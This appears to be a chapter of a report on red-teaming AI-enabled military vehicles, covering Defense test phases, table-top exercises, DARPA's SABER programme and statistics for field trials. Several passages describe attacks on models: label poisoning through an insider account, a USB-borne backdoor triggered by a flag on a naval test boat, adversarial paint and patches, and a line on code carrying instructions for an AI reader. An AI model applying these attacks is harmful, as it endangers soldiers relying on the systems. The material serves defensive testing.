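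Testers return to the first two phases whenever the design, the threat or the place of use changes significantly, and again before phase 5. A programme that is short of time may not complete all six phases. The Department of Defense advises such programmes to protect the early analysis, because without it testers don't know where to focus their limited time.

This testing supplements the security standards that every US military computer system must meet. Under those standards, an assessor checks that each required safeguard is in place, and a senior official then authorises the system to operate. The department calls this process "necessary but not sufficient" because it doesn't show whether the safeguards work together under attack. For example, an intrusion detector may satisfy the standard, but it is no use if it doesn't log the break-in or the operators don't recognise the warning.

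### What replaced the phases

The terms have changed several times. In a memorandum, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, 2014) replaced an earlier "six-step" process for operational cyber tests with a cooperative phase and an adversarial one, which correspond to phases 5 and 6 in the table. Slides from CSIAC (2023), a Department of Defense information centre on cyber security, show how officials mapped all six phases onto a planned new approach, in which data from every test would accumulate and the scope would grow as the system matured.

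The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) announced in a notice that a new manual would retire the six phases and some of their names. DAU expected publication in spring 2024, but the manual took effect only in February 2026. In it, the Department of War replaces the developmental phases with a cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting, which testers repeat throughout a system's life. They choose from 26 types of test, including "purple team" tests that combine cooperative and adversarial tactics.

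Operational testing changed earlier, in December 2024, when the Department of Defense cancelled the 2018 memorandum that had required phases 5 and 6 for all acquisition programmes. The department's survivability manual keeps cooperative and adversarial tests but applies them to every kind of threat, including missiles, jamming, lasers and chemical weapons as well as cyber attacks. It also allows testers to combine several of these threats in a coordinated attack. The services also keep their own instructions. For instance, the Navy's operational testers issued a fourth version of OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) in October 2025.

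The work in the table continues under other names, and the old phases are still a convenient way to describe its order. Two of the 2026 rules are particularly useful for AI. One extends cyber testing to research projects and prototypes, which the directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover. The other forbids testers from leaving out a component because they know it will fail. Even if everyone knows that intruders can get into the scout's update server, the team still has to attack it and report what happened.

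### How a cyber table-top exercise works

A cyber table-top exercise is a wargame played in a meeting room. Nobody touches the equipment, so a programme can hold one before the equipment exists. The exercise is one way to carry out the mission-based risk assessment that ranks attack paths. In official slides, Standard (2021) describes such assessments as essential for deciding what to test.

The Department of War requires these assessments to include people who can represent the attackers, defenders, operators and design engineers. It also wants maintainers, developers and intelligence staff to take part if they are available. The assessments start from the mission, the design, known vulnerabilities, the latest intelligence, earlier test results and the incident response plan.

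The attackers propose a way into the system. The engineers explain whether the design would allow it, the defenders consider whether they would notice the attack, and the operators work out how it would affect the mission. For the scout, an attacker might propose loading a false model from a maintenance laptop. An engineer could object that the laptop checks the digital signature on every file. A mechanic might then admit that the workshop switched off the check because it kept rejecting genuine updates, a fact that no design document would have contained.

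The group then scores each path and recommends repairs and tests. Because the scores are still opinions, the department has a separate type of test to verify them and says the assessment should inform later testing without limiting it.

Participants in the exercise also can't come up with an attack that none of them understands. The 2020 guidebook recommended about 25 kinds of member for the cyber working group, from software architects to anti-tamper specialists, but no AI expert. The developer of a "specialized" component could have provided that expertise, if invited. The 2026 manual adds AI experts "as appropriate". For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense requires the overall test team to include people who know about AI or autonomy, learning models and the related data.

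### What cyber testers miss in a learning system

Cyber testers begin with known flaws. The Department of Defense requires their scanning tools to check at least for entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of software and hardware flaws. If a library in the scout's software has a published flaw, the scan should find it. The scout's trouble with striped trucks has no entry because it comes from a gap in what one model learned, and the model's code may be correct.

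Testers also plan attacks according to the access the enemy starts with. The department lists three starting conditions: no access, access to both the equipment and the network, and access to the network alone. An attacker with only a tin of paint meets the first condition, but a cyber team will probably take "no access" to mean a hacker on the internet and start by looking for an open connection. Testers should also add a case missing from the list, in which the enemy has the equipment but no login, as the militia would after capturing a scout.

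Attacks that use paint leave very little for defenders to detect. A cyber team normally compares its own log of an attack with the defenders' logs to see what they noticed. But if the scout's camera model misses a truck painted with stripes, the scout records an empty road, just as it would if no truck were there. The platoon would then drive into the ambush with nothing in the defenders' logs to show an attack.

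Poisoned data can pass the access checks as well. Suppose an employee at the labelling firm changes 144 labels from "truck" to "no vehicle". She has a valid account, permission to edit those files and a good reason to open them. The firm then signs the finished collection and sends it over an encrypted link. The signature lets the army confirm who sent the files and that nobody altered them on the way. It can't show that the labels were right when the firm signed them, so somebody has to check them against the pictures.

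The cyber rules address part of this problem. The Department of War's examples of attack surfaces tell testers to consider poisoned training data, poisoned model parameters and model extraction. They don't name evasion, the attack that Russian crews have tried with paint and tyres, and none of the department's 26 types of test is specifically for learned models. "System misuse and abuse testing", which examines unexpected ways of using a system, comes closest and could include the stripes if a planner chose to add them.

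The manual on AI-enabled systems lists evasion, the other three attacks on models and "counter-AI techniques", which its glossary doesn't define. For procedures, it refers testers to the general survivability manual. That manual gives detailed instructions for planning vulnerability tests against physical, cyber, electromagnetic and chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and suggests working groups for these four categories, but it has no corresponding section for attacks on a model. It also suggests including experts in "AI-based threats", which could mean people who know how an enemy uses AI but have never attacked a model. A programme could therefore follow both manuals without making anyone responsible for planning the evasion tests.

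### What AI specialists miss

AI specialists have the opposite blind spot. They receive a model file, attack it for several weeks and report how often it fails. Their results apply to that file, but they seldom ask how it will reach the vehicle or who could replace it on the way.

One firm labels the pictures used to train the scout's model, another may supply the public detector that the developers started from, and a training computer produces the finished model. An update server sends it to the army's workshops, where a mechanic loads it from a laptop. An enemy who can replace the file on the server doesn't need to fool the real model. A robust accuracy of 57% against small changes to the pixels, measured on the real model, would not apply to the replacement.

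The Department of War has tests for much of this route. In a software factory test, testers attack the people, tools and computers that produce the software. Supply chain tests concentrate on the parts and suppliers that matter most to the mission and are easiest for an enemy to reach. The department also tells testers to examine the development environment, if possible before anyone writes code in it. For a learned model, the equivalent would be examining the training computer before training starts, because a backdoor is much harder to find afterwards.

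Problems with the datalink can also prevent a correct answer from being acted on. If a jammer blocks the scout's warning, or the receiver accepts an old "road clear" signal, the model's test score stays the same because its answer was still correct.

### Adding AI attacks to the cyber plan

Combining the two kinds of testing is cheapest during phase 1, while the requirements are still in draft. The Department of War expects the cyber working group to propose changes to any requirement that testers can't measure, such as "The model shall resist attack." The group could instead require the scout to find a stated share of trucks under unfamiliar paint and to reject any model file without a valid signature. The scout needs both requirements because they cover different attacks.

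In phase 2, the group draws a diagram of the attack surface. The AI specialists add the labelling firm, the training computer, the store of finished models and everything the camera can see. Beside each item, they write who can change it and who would notice a change. The forest road belongs in the diagram along with the maintenance port, because anybody can change what the camera sees and perhaps nobody would notice.

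Before the attacks of phase 3, testers record how the system normally performs. The department suggests that they also look for traces of earlier intrusions, so that they don't mistake an old break-in for their own work. For an AI model, they can keep a digital fingerprint of the file and its score on a fixed set of pictures. If the score later falls but the fingerprint is unchanged, they should look for the cause in the camera or the road. If the fingerprint has changed and nobody ordered an update, either an intruder or a careless mechanic has altered the file.

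The two groups can then work openly on the same weaknesses. The AI specialists put false labels into a copy of the data through an ordinary employee's account, while the cyber testers watch for alarms. If none go off, they know that access controls won't stop this attack and that the programme has to rely on checking the pictures. They can also try to copy the model through the maintenance port, to test whether an enemy could extract it from a captured vehicle.

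Phase 4 should include attacks that cross from one group's field to the other's. For example, the red team tries to send an altered model through the update server to a test vehicle, then parks a truck in front of the vehicle. A laboratory copy of the scout is good enough for the first attempts, and the department wants programmes to pay for test equipment that they can restore or throw away. Testers on a closed range also don't need to belong to a certified cyber red team, which makes it much easier to bring in a university researcher who knows about backdoors but has never worked on a military network.

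By phase 5, the operational testers have the results of all these attacks. They repeat the most damaging ones on the version that troops will receive and give the results to the red team as reconnaissance. In phase 6, the platoon carries out its mission with the scout, and the red team may combine paint, jamming and any network access it can get. By then, the unit's defenders should know how to recognise a suspicious model. If they have been trained to look only for intruders and viruses, they will miss the altered model during the assessment, a result the programme could have predicted without a field trial.

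### An attack in four steps

The militia has no contacts among the scout's suppliers, but suppose a foreign state decides to help it. The state wants scouts to overlook any truck with a certain mark on its door. To lead a platoon into an ambush, the attack has to succeed at four steps:

1. The attackers take over an account at the firm that maintains the model.
2. They get an altered model past the update server and into the scouts.
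3. A scout meets a marked truck and doesn't report it.
4. The operator doesn't see the truck in the video either, and the platoon advances.

Let $A_1$ to $A_4$ stand for success at each step. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is

$$P(A_1)\times P(A_2\mid A_1)\times P(A_3\mid A_1,A_2)\times P(A_4\mid A_1,A_2,A_3)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each figure after the first has to be the chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. The table compares those figures with the ones that separate teams might get by testing each step alone. All the numbers are invented.

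| Step | Tested alone | Given success so far |
|---|---|---|
| Account at the supplier | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Altered model reaches the scouts | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Marked truck goes unreported | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Operator misses it too | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Whole attack | 0.0008 | 0.045 |

The separate tests give a probability of less than one in a thousand. The correct figure is 4.5%, about 56 times as high. No team made a mistake in its own test. The cyber testers attacked the update server from outside, but the real attackers would use a supplier's account. The AI specialists showed marked trucks to the genuine model, which had not been trained to ignore the mark. The operators in the fourth test knew that the model might miss something and watched the whole video, whereas an operator whose scout has been right all week may have stopped looking.

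Multiplying the separate figures assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This assumption will usually be wrong because attackers choose early steps that make the later ones easier, so multiplying will usually understate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. It can also overstate that chance. For example, if the supplier notices the stolen account, the army will probably suspend all updates and check the model, causing all the remaining steps to fail.

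The risks to the scouts are also linked, because all the scouts take the same update. There is a 10% chance that the altered model reaches them, and if it does, every platoon that meets a marked truck has a 45% chance of driving past it. If ten scouts instead faced separate attacks, each with a 4.5% chance of success, there would be a 37% chance of at least one ambush. The average number of ambushes is 0.45 in both cases. But with a shared update they would come four or five at a time, perhaps on the same morning, which matters to a commander deciding whether to send out all ten.

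Separate teams would also rank the attack too low. The cyber testers find that an outsider might get a false file into the scout, and they give this a likelihood of 2. The vehicle still drives and its radio still works, so they rate the mission effect 2 as well, for a score of 4. The AI specialists know that a hidden mark could cause an ambush, so they rate the effect 5. But they see no way for an enemy to alter the model, so they give it a likelihood of 1, for a score of 5. The correct score combines the cyber team's likelihood with the AI team's effect, which gives 10, the same as for painted vehicles when the militia didn't know the model.

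The Department of War requires testers to assess what happens when an enemy exploits several weaknesses at once. It also lets them split a long attack into separate events, and use simulations where the whole attack would be too dangerous. The results should be as useful as those from a single event. For the scout, this means the third test must use the altered model delivered in the second, and the operator in the fourth must have spent some days with a scout that seemed reliable.

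Sometimes the red team will fail at the first step, such as breaking into a supplier. The test director can then issue a "white card", and everyone carries on as if the step had succeeded. This is a sensible use of test time, since a real enemy could spend a year on the supplier and the red team may have a week. The Department of Defense requires testers to report every white card and how it affected the results. Without that record, officials might believe the team broke into the supplier when it only showed what would follow if somebody did.

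### Three ways to organise the testers

**One mixed team** is the most likely to find attacks like this one. A cyber tester who gets into the update server can work directly with someone who knows how to exploit a model file. DARPA's SABER programme uses a mixed team. The drawback is the shortage of people. The department already describes its cyber test teams as in low supply and high demand, and there are probably fewer people who can attack military AI models. A mixed team also needs a leader who respects both kinds of work, or the members with the less familiar skills will be given only minor tasks.

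**Two teams with a joint plan** are easier to set up because they usually exist already. Each keeps its own methods and qualifications, and the AI team has time for attacks that use paint or decoys, which don't involve a network. But the plan can list only the combined attacks that somebody has thought of in advance. If the cyber team discovers in June that it can replace the model, and the AI team finished its work in April, nobody is left to build the replacement. The teams can reduce this risk by holding the table-top exercise together, testing in the same weeks and exchanging findings every day, although this brings them close to being one team.

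**AI specialists attached to a cyber team** cost the least. Two people might join for the table-top exercise, the attacks on the supply chain and the final assessment. They can use the cyber team's tools and permissions, and a certified red team can take charge whenever the work moves onto a live network. However, the specialists have to work to the cyber team's priorities. A cyber team measures its progress by the systems it has entered, so it may not count a week spent painting trucks as progress.

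The nine-month scout programme has only 30 days of red team work, too few for two teams. It should attach specialists to the cyber team and write the paint trials into the plan as a separate task, with days that the cyber lead can't reassign. A weapon that selects its own targets justifies the cost of a mixed team, because a combined attack could kill people before anyone could object. Two teams make most sense in a large programme with years of testing ahead, provided one person is responsible for attacks that span both teams' work. Nobody seems to have compared the three arrangements on the same system, so this advice rests on reasoning about how the work fits together.

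### Cheaper searches for software flaws

By 2026, AI models had made it much faster to find vulnerabilities in source code. They can read large amounts of code, suggest where it might be vulnerable and write a small test to check. A human team might once have examined only the riskiest tenth of the scout's code, but an AI model can search all of it and repeat the search after every update.

The savings are smaller than they first appear, because testers still have to check each suspected flaw. Suppose the model lists 400 suspected flaws overnight and each takes two hours to check. Checking them all would take one person 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. AI can do some of the checking, but engineers still have to decide which flaws matter to the mission, repair them and check that the repairs haven't broken the steering. Fixing flaws, rather than finding them, becomes the bottleneck. Programmes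 that budgeted for a few serious findings at the end of each test may need to pay for repairs all year round.

Outsiders will send more reports too. The Department of War lets programmes run bug bounties, even on classified systems, in which they invite many people to look for flaws. A participant with a good AI model can submit dozens of reports in a day, some of them wrong. It makes sense to require a working demonstration with each report before a tester spends time on it.

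Access to the code now matters more. The department's advice on contracts includes delivery of the source code, or the right to reverse-engineer the software, where this applies. A programme that gave up both to save money will get less from an AI search than an enemy who has stolen the code. The testers also need a model they can run on a protected network, since the code and the list of its flaws are both worth stealing. If the model can operate other software, they should treat the model as part of the attack surface, because a supplier's code could contain instructions meant for the AI that reads it.

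Enemies can use the same tools, so planners have to revise their older risk scores. The Department of Defense warned in 2020 that a flaw posing little risk to the mission could become serious over time if nobody repaired it. AI searches shorten that time. A flaw that got a likelihood of 1 because an expert would need six months to find it might deserve a 3 once a model can find it in a weekend. For the scout, this raises the risk of attacks through the update server, the laptop and the radio software. The risk from the paint stays the same, because a search of the code won't reveal which trucks the camera model has never learned to recognize.

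## Testing the whole system in the field

Planners can't use a model's failure rate on pictures to predict how often a platoon will drive into an ambush, because the scout vehicle's other sensors, its software and its operator can correct the model's mistakes or make them worse. Testers therefore also have to attack the complete vehicle outdoors.

### From single pictures to a moving vehicle

Suppose the scout's tracking software tries to avoid false alarms by reporting a vehicle only if the model finds it in at least three of five successive video frames. If a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely, the chance of a report from those five frames is:

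| Model finds the truck in a single frame | Scout reports the truck |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 40% | 32% |

An attack that lowers the model's score from 95% to 80% hardly affects the scout, but one that lowers it to 40% does more harm than one would expect from the score. Paint probably makes this worse, because a pattern that hides a truck in one frame is likely to hide it in the next, nearly identical frame. The scout may still report the truck as the scout drives closer, but a report from 20 metres may come too late for the platoon to stop, while one from 150 metres gives it time.

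The other sensors help only if the software uses them for the right purpose. The scout's driving software uses the lidar only to look for obstacles, so the lidar would stop the scout from hitting a striped truck parked across the road but wouldn't help it spot a truck among the trees. Heavy rain or dust can also scatter the laser pulses, and a vehicle that combines its sensors may then depend more on its camera.

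Fallback behaviour and human supervisors also change the result. If the scout stops whenever its sensors disagree, an enemy who can't hide a truck could still delay the platoon. An operator may spot what the model missed, or be busy with another vehicle.

In October 2026, DARPA tested such a combination of people and machines at Fort Knox, Kentucky, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (商傳媒, 2026). Four autonomous ground vehicles took part. One recognised a possible target and stopped, two others covered it, and a human operator fired a simulated rocket that hit a target about 300 yards away. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that the robots can coordinate attacks but, according to a DARPA adviser, don't fire until a human orders it. The Taiwanese report mentions no attempt to deceive the vehicles. A trial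 like this isn't a red team test, but it shows that a system can work, which testers need to know before they attack it.

### Attacks on a Royal Navy test boat

In 2023, researchers at the University of Plymouth tried out their red teaming procedure, RED-AI, by attacking the AI of an uncrewed naval boat at sea (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023, *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*). The Royal Navy uses the boat, Bauza, for experiments. It carries sensors that support submarine hunting, and an operator ashore controls it by satellite. If the link fails, an AI model that uses the boat's camera takes over. The boat then continues its mission unless the model detects an object ahead, in which case it stops and waits for the operator.

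RED-AI has five steps:

1. Agree with the owner on the scope, the access, the risks and how to disclose weaknesses.
2. Gather public and internal information, and work out which attacks are plausible.
3. Attack the AI at each stage of its life, and judge how likely and how harmful each attack would be.
4. Report the weaknesses, recommend repairs and list whatever the team couldn't test properly.
5. Test again after the repairs, and periodically as threats change.

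In the second step, before anyone attacked the boat, the researchers found no defences against attacks on the model and no other type of sensor to back up the camera. They also found published flaws in software that the developers used, though updates would fix most of them.

The most effective attack was a backdoor. Malware on a USB device altered the training, validation and test data so that the model would mislabel any vessel showing a multicoloured flag. Most of the antivirus programs the researchers tried didn't detect the malware. At sea, the boat seemed to behave normally until the flag came into view, then crashed into the vessel. Walter and colleagues write that the boat responded to every kind of object the same way, so a wrong label alone shouldn't have caused a collision. Presumably the software ignored the false label.

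The sea trials also showed effects that a test on stored pictures would have missed. Bright patches worked from further away than camouflage-coloured ones, and the position of the sun made a large difference. Salt and water drops on the camera housing weakened both the model and the attack. The researchers left measuring these effects to later work, so the trials show that a backdoor can work on a moving boat but not how often it does.

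Walter and colleagues tested the other attacks only on digital images. The model detected a vessel in rain and difficult light with a confidence of 0.57, but missed it when a patch was pasted onto its wheelhouse. They consider patches one of the most likely threats because an attacker can design one without access to the model, but their evidence on patches is weaker than their evidence on the backdoor. They consider attacks on individual pixels less likely because an attacker would have to alter the camera feed at up to 60 frames a second, and anyone with that much access could probably take over the boat's computer more easily.

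Bauza's model took input from only one camera. The researchers recommend combining several sensors, but warn that an enemy might disable all but one and then deceive that one. They planned to attack vessels that also use radar, infrared cameras and ship identification signals.

### The gap behind SABER

DARPA bases its programme to attack complete systems on a similar criticism of laboratory work. Its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), states that most published attacks assume full control of the model's input and full access to its parameters. The agency treats the success rates of these attacks as an upper limit and considers it an open question whether attacks on a battlefield would come close to it.

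In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), says that the US military lacks adequate tools, procedures for using them, places to test, and rules for certifying AI red teams. He says that cyber security has all six phases of testing, while AI security has only rough versions of the first three. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says that earlier work has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

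The slides also state that nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. That seems a little too strong, since the Plymouth team had combined malware with a physical flag at sea. However, the team attacked a prototype with the owner's help and did not use electronic warfare, which SABER adds. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says the unexplored problem is how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

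### A ground vehicle, then a drone

SABER consists of two nine-month exercises. Both include four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline, and new ones after that.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Its task | Drive over rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
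| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal imaging |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In three dimensions, from any direction |

According to DARPA's *SABER*, the agency chose types of system that the military could deploy within one to three years. In a question, one bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and the answer neither confirmed nor corrected this. Soldiers already train with RACER vehicles, and DARPA reports that a cavalry unit playing the enemy used them in a live exercise at the Army's National Training Center in November 2025.

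Bastian argues that because the two systems differ so much, attack methods that work on both should also work on new ones. Two systems are a small sample, though. They differ in sensors, movement and mission all at once, so if an attack works only on the vehicle, the comparison alone won't show why.

The red team may attack at eight points, from the places where developers collect training data to the camera's view during a mission. It may enter databases, interfere with sensors, alter the model or query it for information. The harm has to come through the AI, so the team may alter the model to make it steer badly but may not take over the steering directly. This keeps the research focused, but SABER's results won't measure the total risk to a vehicle, because a real enemy will use whichever attack is easier.

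### The red team and its access

Companies and universities that win contracts develop the attacks, and one of them combines the attacks into a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and other research centres, carries them out. The developers of the vehicle or drone provide it and support the experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the agency will assemble the team from specialists and doesn't expect each bidder to cover every skill. Participants in the exercises need a secret clearance, which protects the findings but excludes many researchers who publish on these attacks.

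DARPA's answers to bidders list four levels of access to compare: white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box. In ordinary usage, the first three mean full, partial and no inside knowledge of the model, though a black-box attacker can still query it. DARPA doesn't define hidden-box access, but presumably the attacker can't query the model and has to watch the vehicle from outside.

The solicitation seems to conflict with this, since it says the team will not receive passwords or model parameters before an attack. Both statements can be true if the team's access varies between runs. Published results will therefore need to include the level of access the team had.

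DARPA also planned to vary how noticeable the attacks are, and to judge their effect on a human supervisor's decisions as well as on the machine. It would test poisoned data but wouldn't guarantee that developers would train on it, which is realistic because an enemy can't guarantee that either. Making the systems more robust is outside the programme, although the red team will tell the systems' developers what it found.

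### How DARPA scores the red team

SABER measures the attackers more than the machines. Its score for the red team is

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the exercise. DARPA wants the score to rise above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

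A team could reach the last target without doing any more damage. Suppose the three weights are equal and $P$, $T$ and $C$ are each 0.7 for the baseline attack, which gives a score of 1.43. If the team cuts time and cost to 0.4 each, the score rises by 40% to 2.0, even though the vehicle still drives at 70% of its normal speed. Cheaper and faster attacks do make a system less safe, but a commander would want to see the three figures separately.

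For the drone, the slides instead define $P$ as the rate of failed missions under attack divided by the normal success rate, so an attack that causes more failures gets a worse score. The solicitation's definition avoids this problem and is the one to use.

Later experiments are also hard to compare with the baseline. By month nine, the red team will have spent three experiments learning about the vehicle, so a better score may come from practice instead of better tools. The team could check this by repeating some of its original attacks at each event.

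### Contracts and results so far

DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the first contracts began in February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to DARPA's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists 51 bids for Lockheed Martin's two-year contract, which is worth up to $4.7 million. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks and take part in field tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in March that more awards were possible, so there may be others.

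If the 24-month schedule started with the February contracts, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. DARPA seems to have published no results by early December 2026. Some may never be published, because much of the work is secret and participants need the agency's approval to publish. For now, SABER shows what knowledge DARPA thought was missing and how it planned to get it, but provides no figures on how well attacks work in the field.

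### Real vehicles, simulators and computer-generated forces

Field trials are slow, so testers combine them with simulation. In a live trial, real people use real equipment. In a virtual one, real people use simulated equipment. For example, an operator might steer a scout through a computer-generated forest. In a constructive simulation, software simulates both the people and the equipment. Militaries call these simulated people and equipment computer-generated forces.

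One trial can include all three. The army might put one real scout on a range and show its commander nine more that exist only in software. Testers could then see how the commander reacts when a bad update makes all ten miss trucks on the same morning, without having to build ten prototypes. The simulated militia would follow only the rules somebody wrote for it, so a red team member should control it for at least part of the trial.

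Testers can also insert a simulated truck into the real scout's camera feed. The scout brakes as if the truck were real, and nobody can get hurt. This works well for testing the brakes or the handover to the operator, but much less well for testing paint, because the inserted image never passes through the lens, where glare, salt and water affected the Plymouth trials.

A bench test connects the scout's own computer to simulated sensors. It can run all night and shows whether the compressed model keeps up with the video. Engineers can also replay recordings from earlier drives through a new model. A replay can show whether the new model detects a truck sooner, but not where the scout would have gone next, because the recording follows the old route whatever the model decides.

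### Checking a simulator against live runs

Before a live trial, the simulator's engineers should write down what they expect to happen. The testers then drive the real scout under the same conditions and compare. In this invented example, they measure how far away the scout is when it first reports a truck:

| Truck | Simulator's prediction | Average in live runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 140 m | 135 m |
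| Random paint | 110 m | 100 m |
| Red team's pattern | 90 m | 35 m |

The simulator works well enough for ordinary trucks but poorly for the attack. Someone who had checked it only with ordinary trucks would have trusted it and overestimated the platoon's warning distance by 55 metres.

To find the fault, the engineers compare the camera picture, the model's output, the tracking and the braking in the simulation with those in the live runs, one stage at a time. The simulated paint may, for example, reflect too little light. Comparing the stages can also reveal two errors that cancel out and make the final result look right. After correcting the paint, the engineers need new live runs to check it, because agreement with the runs they used for the correction proves very little.

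Some programmes hope to need far fewer test points. The funding website Granted AI describes a DARPA plan to run a simulated copy of an experimental aircraft in real time during its flights, while an AI agent plans and carries out the tests. The aim is to gather as much evidence as a conventional campaign would from about ten times as many test points. These tests concern the physics of flight, which engineers can model fairly well. It would be unwise to expect the same reduction in tests against a red team, because the red team's job is to find conditions that nobody put into the simulator.

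### Safety, cost and wear

The safety officer's separate stop switch can interfere with a jamming test because many designs brake automatically when the stop radio loses its signal. If the red team's jammer also blocks that radio, the scout will halt every time and the testers will never see how it handles a lost datalink. The stop radio therefore needs a frequency that the jammer doesn't affect, and staff should check this with the jammer on before the scout moves. They also have to keep people out of the vehicle's reach and use dummy ammunition if it carries a weapon.

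Safety measures can change a test's result. For their riskier tests, Walter and colleagues put Bauza's software on a much smaller boat called Yellow Tin and kept the throttle under manual control. These precautions were sensible in a busy port, but a test with a manual throttle can't fully show whether the boat would have stopped by itself. A small boat's camera also probably sits lower and rolls more. Testers who use a substitute should repeat a few of the safer runs on the real vehicle to see whether the two behave alike.

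Cost is the other limit. The three announced SABER contracts total about $12.6 million, excluding the government team and the vehicles. A small programme may have only two prototypes, and if one rolls into a ditch, only one is left for all the other tests. It makes sense to discard weak attacks in bench tests, build the target truck from foam panels and leave the runs most likely to cause damage until last. Driving more slowly also reduces damage, but the camera then captures more frames per metre of road, so the test overstates how well the scout finds trucks.

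### One trial day

The scout's mission takes place before dawn, so the trial should too. This leaves about two hours of suitable light. On a 500-metre stretch of road, a run might take three minutes and resetting the course another 12, which allows eight runs:

| Time | What the scout meets |
|---|---|
| 04:30 | Ordinary truck |
| 04:45 | Truck with the red team's pattern |
| 05:00 | Empty road |
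| 05:15 | Truck with random paint |
| 05:30 | Truck with random paint |
| 05:45 | Empty road |
| 06:00 | Truck with the red team's pattern |
| 06:15 | Ordinary truck |

Before the first run, staff confirm which software is on the scout, set every clock to the same time, clean the lens and test the stop switch. The safety officer also explains to everyone who has the authority to stop a run, which should be anyone on the range.

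**Baseline runs** use the ordinary truck and the empty road. Without the empty road, a scout that reports trucks everywhere would look perfect. The second half of the schedule reverses the order of the first, so each condition has the same average time of day. If testers did all the baseline runs first, they couldn't tell the effect of the paint from that of the increasing daylight. Running the ordinary truck at the start and end also helps to reveal a camera that has come loose during the morning. The order should change from day to day, and the operator shouldn't know it.

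**Attacked runs** follow the same route at the same speed as the baseline. The truck with random paint serves as a control. The team changes one thing at a time at first, then tries combinations, such as paint with jamming, on later days. Runs that test only jamming can wait until after sunrise, since they don't depend on the light. Eight runs are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they may show which attacks need more days of testing.

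A safety stop ends the run, and the scout stays where it is until the engineers have saved its data and know why somebody stopped it. The testers keep the run in the results under a separate heading, because deleting stopped runs would tend to remove those in which the attack did the most harm.

**Recording** has to cover every stage between the truck and the platoon. The scout stores the raw sensor data, the model's output, the tracker's decisions and the motor commands on board, because a jammer could block a radio copy. Other equipment records the scout's true position, the light, the weather, the operator's screen and what the operator did. From these records, the engineers might discover that in the 06:00 run the model detected the truck in two frames out of five, the tracker discarded it as a false alarm, and the operator was looking at the map. If they knew only that the truck was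 missed, they would retrain the model, when changing the tracker might have been enough.

**The debrief** starts with the operator, alone, before anyone explains the attacks. The interviewer asks what the operator saw in each run and how sure they were, because a question such as "Did you see the truck at six o'clock?" would reveal that there was a truck. The red team and the engineers then watch the recordings together and agree on what happened before they discuss why. They choose the next day's runs, and staff reload the scout's software from a clean copy in case an attack has left something behind.

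## Judging the results, fixing faults and testing again

Suppose tests like this morning's continue for a month, and the scout reports the truck in time in all 60 runs with the red team's paint. The official who decides whether to field the scout will ask how safe it is. Even a scout that misses one truck in 50 would get through 60 runs without a miss about 30% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

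### What a clean result proves

Statisticians ask how high the failure rate could be before 60 clean runs became hard to believe. If the scout fails in a share $p$ of runs, and no run affects another, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, "hard to believe" means a chance of 5%, which gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

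| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Mornings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 3 |
| 20 | 14% | 10 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30 |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 150 |

The last column assumes two runs with the red team's pattern each morning, as in the trial schedule. After 60 runs without a miss, the official can be fairly confident that the scout misses fewer than one in 20 trucks painted this way. The true miss rate may be much lower, but showing that it is below 1% would take five times as many mornings.

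A single miss in the 60 runs would raise the limit to 7.7%, and showing a rate below 1% would then take 473 runs. This gives the programme a strong incentive to decide afterwards that the failed run didn't count, perhaps because the lens was dirty. The testers should therefore write down before the trials what makes a run invalid.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the red team drove ten runs against each of six paint patterns, the official has 60 runs but only six patterns. If none of the six defeated the scout, the upper limit on the share of patterns that would defeat it is 39%, even if the team picked the six at random.

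Updates cause a similar problem. If developers changed the model twice during the month, each version may have had only 20 runs, which leaves a limit of 14% for the version that troops will use.

### An enemy who looks for the exception

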